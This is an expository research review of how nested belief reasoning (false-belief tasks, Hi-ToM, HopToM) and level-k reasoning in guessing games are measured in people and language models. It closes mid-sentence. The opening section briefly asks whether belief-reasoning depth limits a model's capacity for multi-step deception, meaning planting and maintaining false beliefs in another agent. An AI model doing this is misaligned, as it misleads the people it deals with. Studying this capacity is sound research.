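# Nested belief reasoning and strategic depth in language models that play games

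## What are nested beliefs, and what is a level of reasoning in a game?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. A nested belief is a belief about a belief. For example, a card player may wonder what an opponent believes about the cards, and then what the opponent believes about the player's own beliefs. Psychologists have studied how children come to understand nested beliefs since the early 1980s, mostly by telling them short stories and asking questions about the stories. In the 1990s, economists studied the same kind of reasoning by having people play simple games for money and working out from their choices how many steps of "I think that you think" each player had taken.

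Researchers now apply both measures to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One question is whether a model that answers deeper belief questions also reasons more steps ahead in guessing games, bluffing games and negotiation. Another is whether depth of belief reasoning limits multi-step deception, which means creating and maintaining a false belief in another agent over several linked statements or moves. It may not, because a deceiver might understand the victim's beliefs well and still plan badly or contradict an earlier lie.

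### Stories about beliefs

The basic story test is the false-belief task. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original design in 1983, and PsychTable's catalogue entry *Theory of Mind* reprints their abstract. Children aged three to nine watched a character put an object in one place, then saw it moved to another while the character was away. To answer correctly, a child had to realise that the character believed the object was still in the first place. The belief has to be false because a child who knows nothing about minds could answer correctly about a true belief by saying where the object is.

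The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* retells a well-known version in which Sally puts a ball in a basket and goes outside, and Anne moves it to a box. Five-year-olds expect Sally to look in the basket, while three-year-olds consistently expect her to look in the box, where the ball is.

The order of a belief is the number of nested mental states in it. "Ben thinks the cake is in the cupboard" is first order, and "Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is in the cupboard" is second order. Children generally can't answer questions about second-order beliefs until they are about six or seven.

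One story can support questions of every order. Ben puts a cake in the cupboard and leaves the kitchen. Amy then moves the cake to the fridge, where it stays. The table adds one fact to the story at a time.

| What happens | First order: where does Ben think the cake is? | Second order: where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? | Third order: where does Ben think Amy thinks he thinks it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
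| Amy moves the cake while Ben is out | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Ben watches her through the window and believes she has not noticed him | Fridge | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Amy did see him, reflected in the oven door, and Ben does not realise it | Fridge | Fridge | Cupboard |

Each new fact moves the mistaken belief up one level of nesting. At first, Ben is wrong about the cake. With the second fact, Amy is wrong about what Ben believes. Once Amy has seen the reflection, Ben is wrong about what Amy believes.

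All three questions in the top row have the same answer, so anyone who can work out Ben's first-order belief will also get the third-order question right. In some stories, then, a question is easier than its wording suggests. For this reason, some researchers instead count effective order, the number of distinct events needed to determine the successive layers of belief.

The story also suggests why we might expect liars to need nested beliefs. Suppose Amy wants to tell Ben that she never touched the cake. If he was out, the lie will work. If he was at the window and she didn't notice him, the lie will fail, and she won't expect it to. If she saw the reflection, she knows the lie would fail and won't try it.

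### The beauty contest

In a game, the experimenter infers the player's beliefs from the player's choice instead of asking about them. Economists have most often used the beauty contest game for this purpose. Its name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, replaced the faces with numbers. In a classroom, each person in a group of 15 to 18 wrote down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to a fixed fraction *p* of the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13, and tied winners split the prize. In four of her sessions, with 67 people in total, *p* was 2/3.

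A player's best response is the action that pays most, given what the player expects the others to do. Here it is, to a close approximation, two thirds of whatever average the player expects. (The player's own number also pulls the average a little. In a group of 15 whose other members average 50, the number that lands exactly on target is 32.6, not 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that anyone made this correction.)

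What average should one expect? Nagel's answer starts from a player who does not reason about the others at all. Such a player might pick at random, which gives 50 on average, or might pick 50 because it stands out. This is the level-0 anchor. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and best-responds, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on upwards:

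- Level 0: 50
- Level 1: 50 × 2/3 = 33.3
- Level 2: 33.3 × 2/3 = 22.2
- Level 3: 22.2 × 2/3 = 14.8
- Level *k*: 50 × (2/3)^*k*

The guesses shrink towards 0, and everybody choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. No other set of guesses qualifies, because if any guess is above 0, the target is below the highest guess, and whoever made that guess would improve their chances by going lower.

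Real players start far from the equilibrium. In Nagel's first round with *p* = 2/3, the mean guess was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number (Nagel counted 30 to 37 as level 1 and 20 to 25 as level 2). Between 6 and 10 percent, depending on *p*, were at level 3 or above.

The same people then played three more rounds, seeing the results each time, and their guesses dropped. Nagel did not interpret the drop as deeper reasoning, because a guess's level depends on the anchor, the number from which the steps are counted, and the anchor changes in repeated play. In one session the median guess fell from 33 in the first round to 10 in the fourth. A guess of 10 is almost exactly level 4 if the anchor is 50, but by the fourth round nobody had reason to start there. The players had just seen a mean of 20.2, and a guess of 10 is about two steps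 from that. Across her sessions, the most common depth stayed at two steps while the guesses fell.

### Expecting a mixture

In the level-*k* model, a level-5 player can compute five steps but, oddly, believes that every other player computes exactly four. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which a player expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels, in roughly their true proportions. Their paper calls the levels "steps".

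The proportions come from a Poisson distribution, which a single number τ (tau) fixes. τ is the average number of steps in the population, and the share of players who take *k* steps is

*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) × τ^*k* / *k*!

This choice is based on the idea that each further step strains working memory more than the last, so fewer and fewer people go on. A step-*k* player assumes that everyone else takes fewer than *k* steps, and rescales the shares of those lower steps to add up to one. The player therefore assigns step *h* a share of *f*(*h*) divided by the sum *f*(0) + … + *f*(*k*−1).

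With τ = 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest as a reasonable default for many games, *f*(0) is 0.223 and *f*(1) is 0.335. A step-2 player considers only these two groups, whose shares rescale to 40 and 60 percent. The player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. Kader and Lee (2025) use the same 40/60 mixture in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* to introduce the model, which they then fit, alongside level-*k*, to language models' guesses.

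Carrying the calculation further shows how far the two models part company.

| Steps of reasoning | Level-*k* guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 |

In the right-hand column, extra thinking soon stops mattering because the player knows that most people in the room take one or two steps. A player with unlimited reasoning ability and a correct picture of this population would guess about 22, and an experimenter using the middle column to assign levels would put that player at level 2.

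### The 11–20 game

The beauty contest has other limits as a measure of reasoning depth. A player may guess low because they know the equilibrium is 0 and adjust upwards from it, without counting steps. A small change in what a player expects also changes the guess, as the gap between 22.2 and 26.7 shows. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game designed to avoid these problems.

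Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who does not want to think about the opponent would naturally ask for 20, the largest sure amount. The best response to 20 is 19 (level 1), which pays 39. The best response to 19 is 18 (level 2), and the best response to 18 is 17 (level 3). The arithmetic is easy, so players are unlikely to get it wrong.

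A player's level of reasoning is easier to infer from their choice in this game than in the beauty contest, for several reasons. A request of 19 is also the best response to an opponent who picks at random, so the first step does not depend on a single assumption about level 0. Later steps can still hold when a player is unsure what the opponent will do. For example, a player who thinks the opponent will ask for either 19 or 20 should choose 18 as long as the chance of 19 is above 52.5 percent. Undercutting continues down to 11, and the best reply to 11 is 20, so the game has no equilibrium in which each player chooses a single number, and no number that players could choose just because they recognise it as the textbook solution.

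Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. Six percent asked for 20, 12 percent for 19, 30 percent for 18 and 32 percent for 17. The remaining fifth were spread across the numbers from 11 to 16, which would be levels 4 to 9 by the rule. But in their written explanations, students often described these choices as guesses, and only one explained a request of 16 as four steps of reasoning. High levels inferred from choices alone are therefore doubtful, even in this game.

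Nagel described her levels in terms of orders of belief. A level-1 player holds a first-order belief about what the others will do, and a level-2 player holds a second-order belief about the others' first-order beliefs. Recent work such as *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) still builds on her definitions. Nagel counts the player's own belief, but the order of a story question counts only the characters' beliefs and leaves out the answerer's, so a player's level is one higher than the order of the matching story question. A level-2 player has to attribute a single belief to the opponent, as "Where does Ben think the cake is?" requires. The second-order question about Amy and Ben corresponds to level 3.

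Even this correspondence between levels and nested beliefs is loose. Arad and Rubinstein point out that a level-3 player need not think any nested thoughts. The player can reason that a level-0 player asks for 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, so a level-2 player asks for 18, so the right request is 17, remembering only the last number at each step. Someone could do these three subtractions flawlessly and still be unable to follow the story of the cake. Whether the two abilities occur together is therefore an empirical question.

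### Capacity and displayed level

A low observed level does not necessarily mean that a player has limited ability, because the level reflects both what the player can compute and what the player expects of the opponents. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) note that the best request in the 11–20 game depends on the player's abilities and on beliefs about how others will reason.

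Suppose a very strong reasoner meets an opponent who will ask for 19. The best request is 18, which pays 38 shekels, while going one step deeper, to 17, pays only 17. The strong reasoner should therefore play level 2, and will look the same as someone who can reason no more than two steps. Reasoning too deeply can also lose the beauty contest. If 14 of 15 players guess 33.3 and the last plays the equilibrium of 0, the target is 20.7, and the last player is further from it than everyone else.

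Something close to this happened in Nagel's sessions. Two thirds of her first-round mean is about 25, which she classed as a level-2 guess. Many of her players therefore did about as well as anyone in that room could have, however deeply they were able to reason. She wrote that a higher level combines more strategic play with "the belief that the other players are also more strategic."

The best evidence that expectations matter comes from experiments that change them while leaving ability alone. Arad and Rubinstein gave randomly chosen students in the same classes a second version of their game, changing only one rule so that a player who asked for 20 would also get the bonus if the opponent asked for 11. This made 20 a little more attractive. The share of students at levels 1 to 3 hardly changed (79 percent against 74), but choices within that range shifted to lower levels. Requests of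 19 rose from 12 percent to 47 percent, and requests of 17 fell from 32 percent to 10. Because the versions were assigned at random, a difference in cleverness is unlikely to explain the shift. The natural interpretation, which Arad and Rubinstein share, is that students expected more people to ask for 20, so they asked for 19 to undercut them.

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) varied what players of the two-thirds game believed about their opponents' sophistication, and found that choices depended crucially on those beliefs. They concluded that a person's true level may differ from the level their choices show.

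Limited capacity may still keep some people from reasoning at higher levels. Arad and Rubinstein infer that their students stopped at level 3 because the students did not expect others to go beyond two steps, but they also suspect a mental limit, since most people cannot follow a sentence with four nested "thinks that" clauses. Camerer and colleagues leave both explanations open for the beauty contest. Their estimates of τ run from about 0 among students at a community college to 3.7 among game theorists. These differences don't necessarily reflect ability, because the game theorists were playing other game theorists and had good reason to expect them to reason further.

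One way to separate the two is to remove the uncertainty about opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes a control task that does this, a beauty contest against computerised players whose choices the human subjects knew in advance. Of 72 people, 59 gave the best response, and the other 13 failed at something more basic than judging their opponents. But the task tests only the last step, and someone may respond correctly to known choices yet fail to act on beliefs they have formed themselves. Asking players to state those beliefs could help, but it can also change how they play. Camerer and colleagues note that people sometimes take more steps of reasoning when they first have to say what they expect others to do.

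Experimenters usually assume the anchor, which adds further uncertainty. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked it with 72 students in Virginia in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*. Each student wrote a message to persuade a teammate to adopt a suggested number, which gave them a reason to explain their thinking. The average suggestion was 36.56, almost the same as Nagel's mean three decades earlier. But among the 35 students whose messages revealed a starting point, the mean estimate of unthinking players' average was 57.57, and only 13 put it at exactly 50. Starting from 57.57 rather than 50 moves level 1 to 38.4 and level 2 to 25.6, shifts that are tolerable in the beauty contest.

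They are not tolerable in a reordered 11–20 game that the same students played. Ten boxes stood in a row, numbered from 19 at the far left down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. A player won the bonus by picking the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. Counting leftwards from the assumed anchor of 20, a choice of 19 is level 9. Yet 47 of the 72 students suggested 19 or 20, and 34 of those 47 mentioned securing a safe payoff. When Wang and colleagues replaced the assumed anchor with non-strategic students' actual suggestions, 19 became level 1 and 20 became level 2.

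When they used the students' choices as a proxy for depth, a student's depth in the beauty contest was unrelated to their depth in the reordered game (a rank correlation of −0.02). Levels that research assistants assigned from the written messages were positively correlated across the two games, at 0.26 or 0.27 depending on how generously the assistants read the messages, but neither correlation was quite significant at the usual threshold. If choices in two games rank the same people differently, a belief test can hardly agree closely with both. A weak correlation between belief scores and levels may therefore reflect how the experimenter inferred the levels more than it reflects the players.

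## How deep are the belief questions that language models get right?

Belief scores, like levels inferred from choices, may overstate how deeply a model reasons, because a story can make a nested question easier than it sounds. Researchers who test language models have mostly ignored this and treated the order of the question as the depth of the reasoning.

### From near zero to "adult human performance"

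*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was the first test for language models to go beyond second-order belief questions. In its stories, five characters enter a room, and each in turn moves an object or leaves it alone before walking out. In half of the stories, some characters then make false claims about where the object is. Every story comes with five multiple-choice questions, one for each order from zero (where the object really is) to four.

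GPT-4, the best of the four models He and colleagues tested, got 59 percent right overall. They also computed a stricter score, which credits an answer only if the model has correctly answered every lower-order question about the same story. This score fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four. The strict score cannot rise with order, but ordinary accuracy also fell steeply. Prompting GPT-4 to write out its reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, improved its result by less than two points.

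For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote seven short stories about social situations, with true-or-false statements about what the characters think, want and know. They gave the statements to GPT-4 and to 29,259 people in Britain, one statement per person. On sixth-order statements, GPT-4 scored 92.9 percent and the adults scored 82.1 percent. The journal version (2026) still states that GPT-4 exceeded human performance at that order.

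That claim is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers' own test found no significant difference at sixth order. There were 14 sixth-order statements, each tested under four conditions, and the model got 52 of 56 correct while the adults got 46. At fifth order the adults did significantly better, with 98.2 percent against the model's 82.1. The adults' scores are also majority votes, so a statement counts as correct if most of the people who saw it were right. "Sixth order" also counts the respondent's own mental state as one of the six levels.

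In a newer test on Hi-ToM, GPT-5.4 did better on fourth-order questions than on second-order ones. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, gave the model 80 questions of each order and let it reason before answering. It got 60 percent right at second order, 69 percent at third and 71 percent at fourth. If each added name required another step of reasoning, the fourth-order questions should have been the hardest.

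### Counting the events behind an answer

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It measures a question's depth by its effective order rather than by the number of names in it.

Take the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" To find its effective order, build the question up one name at a time, and for each layer find the latest event that settles it. An event settles "Where does Amy think the cake is?" if it fixed Amy's own belief. It settles "Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is?" if Amy knows about the event and believes that Ben does too, and so on down the chain. If *s*ⱼ is the latest event that settles the layer with *j* names, a question with *k* names has effective order

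*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}|,

the number of distinct events in the list. It can't exceed *k*, and a question has full effective order when it equals *k*.

The question can be asked about two stories. In the first, all four are in the kitchen, in plain view of each other, when somebody moves the cake to the fridge, and nothing happens afterwards. In the second, all four see the cake on the table. Dan leaves, and the other three watch the cake go into the cupboard. Carol leaves, and Amy and Ben watch it go into the fridge. Then Ben leaves, and Amy puts it in the oven. Nobody who has left learns of the later moves, and those who stay know this.

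| Layer of the question | All four watch the last move | They leave one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think the cake is? | Fridge (last move) | Oven (fourth event) |
| …Amy thinks Ben thinks…? | Fridge (last move) | Fridge (third event) |
| …Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks…? | Fridge (last move) | Cupboard (second event) |
| …Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks…? | Fridge (last move) | Table (first event) |
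| Effective order | 1 | 4 |

The question is worded identically in both stories. In the first, a model could answer correctly by ignoring all four names and reporting where the cake is.

Full effective order does not rule out every shortcut, though. In the second story, "the table" is also where Dan thinks the cake is, so a model could skip the first three names and still answer correctly. This shortcut fails if Dan stands in the garden and watches through the window, unnoticed, as Amy puts the cake in the oven. Dan then believes the cake is in the oven, while the nested answer is still the table and the effective order is still 4. You and colleagues therefore check separately for coinciding answers.

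### What the older tests measured

You et al. audited the highest-order questions in three existing tests. In ToMi (2019), 36.2 percent of the 1,998 second-order questions had full effective order. In ExploreToM (2025), 6.6 percent of 3,298 second-order questions about locations did. In Hi-ToM, only three of the 120 fourth-order questions (2.5 percent) did.

The average fourth-order question in Hi-ToM has an effective order of 2.07, not much above the 1.40 of the second-order questions. Layers are lost mostly because an added character saw the same event as the others, or because the characters left at different times but nobody moved the object in between. In 85 percent of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question, compared with 67 percent at second order. This may be why GPT-5.4 did better at fourth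 order than at second.

The audit also found conflicting official answers in Hi-ToM, which includes each question twice, once for each style of prompt. The two copies have different official answers for 138 of the 600 questions, including 55 of the 120 at fourth order. A model that reasons perfectly and answers consistently would be marked wrong on one copy of each of those 138 questions.

The test that Street and colleagues used had no record of events, so You and colleagues had a language model identify the events behind each statement. The "sixth-order" statements contained three or four nested states and had an average effective order of 2, and no statement in the test had an effective order above 3. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three nested states, what the character thinks about the others' thoughts is stated outright in the story. GPT-4's score of 92.9 percent is therefore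 good evidence that it understood the stories, but very little evidence of whether it can reason about deeply nested beliefs.

### Questions of known depth

To build a test with reliable depth, You and colleagues decided who sees what, and who knows about it, before writing any story. They made ten such plans, varied the names, settings and objects to get 100 sets of events, and wrote each set as both prose and a script. The resulting test, HopToM, has 200 texts with nine questions each. Five of the nine are certified to have full effective order, one at each order from first to fifth, which gives 1,000 certified questions. The other 800 are controls that sound just as nested, but some of their layers collapse or a simpler question has the same answer. Models answer in their own words.

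The table shows the percentage of certified questions that four models got right under direct prompting, where the model answers without reasoning first.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
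| Mean | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

The overall decline is large, but small differences between neighbouring columns mean little. Each column's 200 questions come from only ten plans, so they are far from 200 independent tests.

Two models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth, and You et al. suggest that this is because of how the test was built. As in the story where people leave one by one, deeper layers of a certified question depend on earlier events, so the deepest layer depends on something that happened near the beginning. A model that simply names an early location may be right by luck.

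Nesting is only one source of difficulty. Even at first order, the models missed about a quarter of the questions. The stories contain lies, misperceptions and late arrivals, all of which a reader has to track. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this tracking matters in other belief tests. They had GPT-4o translate each story into a formal list of actions, used an ordinary program to work out the state of the world after each action, and then gave the model this record along with the question. On MMToM-QA, a test about people's beliefs and goals as they move around a house, accuracy rose from 61.4 percent to 88.3 percent, above the human score of 82.5 percent. A model can thus score low on a belief test because it loses track of objects, which players of the beauty contest don't have to follow.

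You and colleagues also studied the errors of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, whose internal workings can be inspected. At fourth order, 75 percent of Gemma's wrong answers and 50 percent of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. They then hid single paragraphs of the story from the models. For errors of this type, the paragraph that settles the shorter question usually had the most influence on the answer. Hiding the paragraph with the right evidence made almost no difference, so these models seem to stop partway through the chain of beliefs.

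Results from the same two models show that shortcuts can produce right answers even to certified questions. On certified questions of second order and above, Gemma got 64 percent right and Qwen 56 percent when the answer matched that of a simpler question, but both got about 10 percent right when it did not.

People find the questions hard too, although the evidence is thin. In a pilot study, 20 people read three of the stories and answered 58 percent of the certified questions correctly at first order, 32 percent at second, 58 percent at third, 7 percent at fourth and 12 percent at fifth. Unlike the models, they could not reread the stories while answering, so the results can't show whether people or models reason more deeply. A more informative result is that, at fourth order, the same people got 42 percent of the controls right but only 7 percent of the certified questions, even though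 both kinds name four characters.

### How much reasoning helps

The 20 percent score at fourth order is for models that answer immediately. On the 500 certified questions about the prose stories, a chain of thought raised the mean score across all orders from 39.7 percent to 55.2 percent, and the models scored 39.3 percent at fourth order. When You and colleagues turned on extended thinking, which lets the models reason at length before replying, the mean was 60.5 percent at fourth order and 57.9 percent at fifth. Accuracy still falls with depth, but much less than when the models answer immediately.

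Earlier in 2026, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, were more pessimistic about reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. They concluded that long deliberation hurts on complex belief questions. On Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 20 percent right, while the related non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 got 61 percent. Increasing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 lowered its Hi-ToM score from 84 to 69 percent.

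A simpler explanation is that many of R1's wrong answers may be unfinished. They limited outputs to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) wherever the limit was adjustable, and R1's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length at which such a limit would cut off English text. One of their own experiments fits this explanation: when they stopped a small Qwen model after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its score rose from 48 percent to 71 percent. Their results are therefore poor evidence that reasoning itself does harm, and the gains on HopToM suggest the opposite.

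Reasoning also seems to make models less easily fooled by small changes to familiar stories. Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) made this weakness well known by showing that minor edits could flip a model's answer even though the principle behind the story stayed the same. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories of this kind, so that models could not have seen them in training. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning switched off, Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes.

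Claude earned full marks on 10 of the 14 altered questions with reasoning on and on 4 with reasoning off. Almost every model failed the remaining four questions, which used two kinds of alteration. In one story, someone leaves a flower on top of a chest, and it is gone when he returns. The models answered as if this were a standard false-belief story, saying he would look on the chest, although he would see at a glance that the flower was not there. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning helps models find solutions more reliably but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. Their test is small and measures robustness on shallow questions, so a model could do well on it and still fail fourth-order questions.

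### Choosing a measure of depth

Among these scores, accuracy on HopToM's certified questions, reported separately for each order, is the best available measure of depth. It would be even better if it counted only questions whose answers differ from those of simpler questions. Top-level scores on ToMi, ExploreToM, Hi-ToM and the test by Street and colleagues can show that a model follows stories and distinguishes one character's knowledge from another's, but not how many layers of belief it handles.

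A score on a deep test still depends on how the researchers ask the questions. When You and colleagues offered seven options for each question about the prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5's score (controls included) rose from 34.0 percent to 92.4, moving it from last of the four models to first, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2 to 30.0. Guessing among seven options would yield about 14 percent, so either the options give strong hints or the open-ended score understates what Claude can work out. Showing models examples can also raise scores. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) showed two small models up to four answered questions before each new one, and the models' Hi-ToM scores rose from about 41 percent to about 60.

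Results from Lei and colleagues' method show how hard it is to compare tests. The method has the model rebuild the story as the first named character saw it, then rebuild that version from the next character's viewpoint, and so on. GPT-5.4 used it to answer all 400 of their Hi-ToM questions correctly. When You and colleagues ran the method on HopToM with four other models, it averaged 45 percent at fourth order. Some of that gap must come from differences in models, prompts or scoring, and not just from the depth of the questions, because the method also averaged only 72 percent on Hi-ToM in their tests.

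A fair comparison would therefore test the same model on belief questions and games under the same conditions, with reasoning either on or off throughout. It would also focus on the first three orders of belief, which cover the levels at which most people play the guessing games.

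## How many steps do language models reason in number games?

Economists estimate how deeply a group of people reasons by fitting a model, such as the cognitive hierarchy, to the group's choices in a game. Kader and Lee did the same with language models. They had each language model play every version of a game 100 times, starting afresh each time, so that each play stood in for a different person. They then estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps, from these choices.

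The study compared three standard models with three reasoning models. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the estimates are better evidence of the difference between the two kinds of model than of what current models can do.

The three games were the beauty contest with 11 players, the 11–20 game, and a guessing game in which each of two players has their own range and target. For example, the first player may guess from 100 to 900 and aims for half of the other's guess, while the second may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for one and a half times the first's. Level-0 players pick at random, which gives 500 and 300 on average. At level 1, the first player guesses 150, and the second guesses 500 because their target of 750 is out of range. At level 2, the guesses are 250 and 225, so the first player's guess rises from level 1, whereas guesses in the beauty contest fall with each level.

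| Estimated steps (τ) | Beauty contest, target 2/3 | Beauty contest, target 4/3 | Guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | not run | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
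| People, from earlier experiments | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

The reasoning models mostly did better than the standard ones. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have no score in the guessing game because they got almost every practice question about best responses wrong. Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models often do as well as people or better, although people did much better in the 11–20 game.

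The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between models. A τ of 0 for the standard beauty contest would mean that nobody reasoned, yet almost half of Nagel's players chose numbers close to level 1 or level 2. The human estimates also vary from 0 to 3.01 between versions of the beauty contest, which suggests that a single average describes these groups poorly. In the guessing game, o1-preview's lead over people is within the margin of error.

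The model fitted to the 11–20 scores treats any request of 15 or lower as random, so if a language model reasoned five steps and asked for 15, this method would miss it. The fitted model classed much of o1-preview's and Claude Sonnet 4's play as either random or level 0.

The highest estimate in the study, 7.09 for o1-preview, comes from a beauty contest with only two players. In that version, the lower number always wins, so a player can choose 0 without forming any belief about the opponent. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of deep strategic reasoning.

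Standard language models also showed low levels of reasoning in other games. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) fitted similar models to the choices of six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in 15 games with small payoff tables. The estimated averages were between about 0.4 and 1.2 steps, and each language model's estimate changed little when its opponent changed.

### Reasoning or recall?

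A model can guess low in the beauty contest without reasoning about the other players. Textbooks and papers give the game's equilibrium, 0, and the numbers people usually choose, and a model may have learned both in training. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues more generally that models retrieve the published solutions to famous games, and predicts that they will make errors particular to models in games whose solutions are not in the training text.

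Kader and Lee suspect that something similar explains the low scores in the 4/3 column. When the multiplier is above 1, guesses rise with each level instead of falling. Level 1 is 66.7, level 2 is 88.9, and level 3 reaches the upper limit of 100. The reasoning is no harder, but in most published examples the guesses fall. People also score low in this version, so the shortage of published examples with rising guesses isn't the only possible explanation.

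*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by replacing named games and their familiar wording with tables of random payoffs. Success fell to 34 percent when each player had two options, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Solved examples lowered success on the smallest tables from 34 to 10 percent, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model was matching templates. But some random games have only equilibria in which players randomise, and finding those takes algebra, so a failure may reflect poor calculation as well as the lack of a memorised answer.

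There is also evidence that models don't rely on recall alone. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people across a large set of small games, graded by complexity. The standard models made fewer equilibrium choices as complexity rose (correlations of −0.40 to −0.42), much as people did (−0.44). The reasoning model GPT-OSS had a nearly perfect score and declined far less (−0.18). A model seems unlikely to do this well across so many games by remembering each one.

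### A game with a different number for every level

To separate reasoning from recall, an experimenter needs an unfamiliar game. To measure depth, the game also has to give every level its own answer. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, state this second requirement formally. If *a*(*k*) is the choice of a level-*k* player, a game is distinguishable up to depth *K* when

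*a*(*j*) ≠ *a*(*k*) for all 0 ≤ *j* < *k* ≤ *K*.

In some games, the levels start to repeat almost at once. In a simple game about dividing items, for instance, level 2 makes the same proposal as level 0. In any game with a limited set of numbers, the levels must eventually repeat, so *K* is finite.

Their new game, Ring 11–20, satisfies the condition up to depth 9. Five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player receives the number they chose, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's number, and another 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A player at any higher level expects both neighbours to be one level below their own.

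| Level | Expects neighbours to choose | Best response | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 17 + 10 = 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 14 + 10 = 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 11 + 10 = 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 15 + 10 = 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 12 + 10 = 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 19 + 3 = 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 16 + 10 = 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 13 + 10 = 23 |

Each level's choice is 3 lower than the previous level's until level 4. If the neighbours choose 11, going down to 8 yields only 18, taking 20 with no bonus yields 20, and going up to 18 yields 21 because it earns the smaller bonus. The same thing happens at level 7. At level 10, the best response to 13 is 20, which is also the level-0 choice, so choosing 20 doesn't show which of the two levels a player is using.

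The jumps make it possible to detect a model that works out the first two steps and then keeps subtracting 3. Such a model would produce 20, 17, 14, 11, 8, 5, and the numbers from level 4 onwards match no level.

Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three existing games so that each level has its own number. They changed the 11–20 game a little further, so that its published solution is no longer the best choice. The adapted games work as follows:

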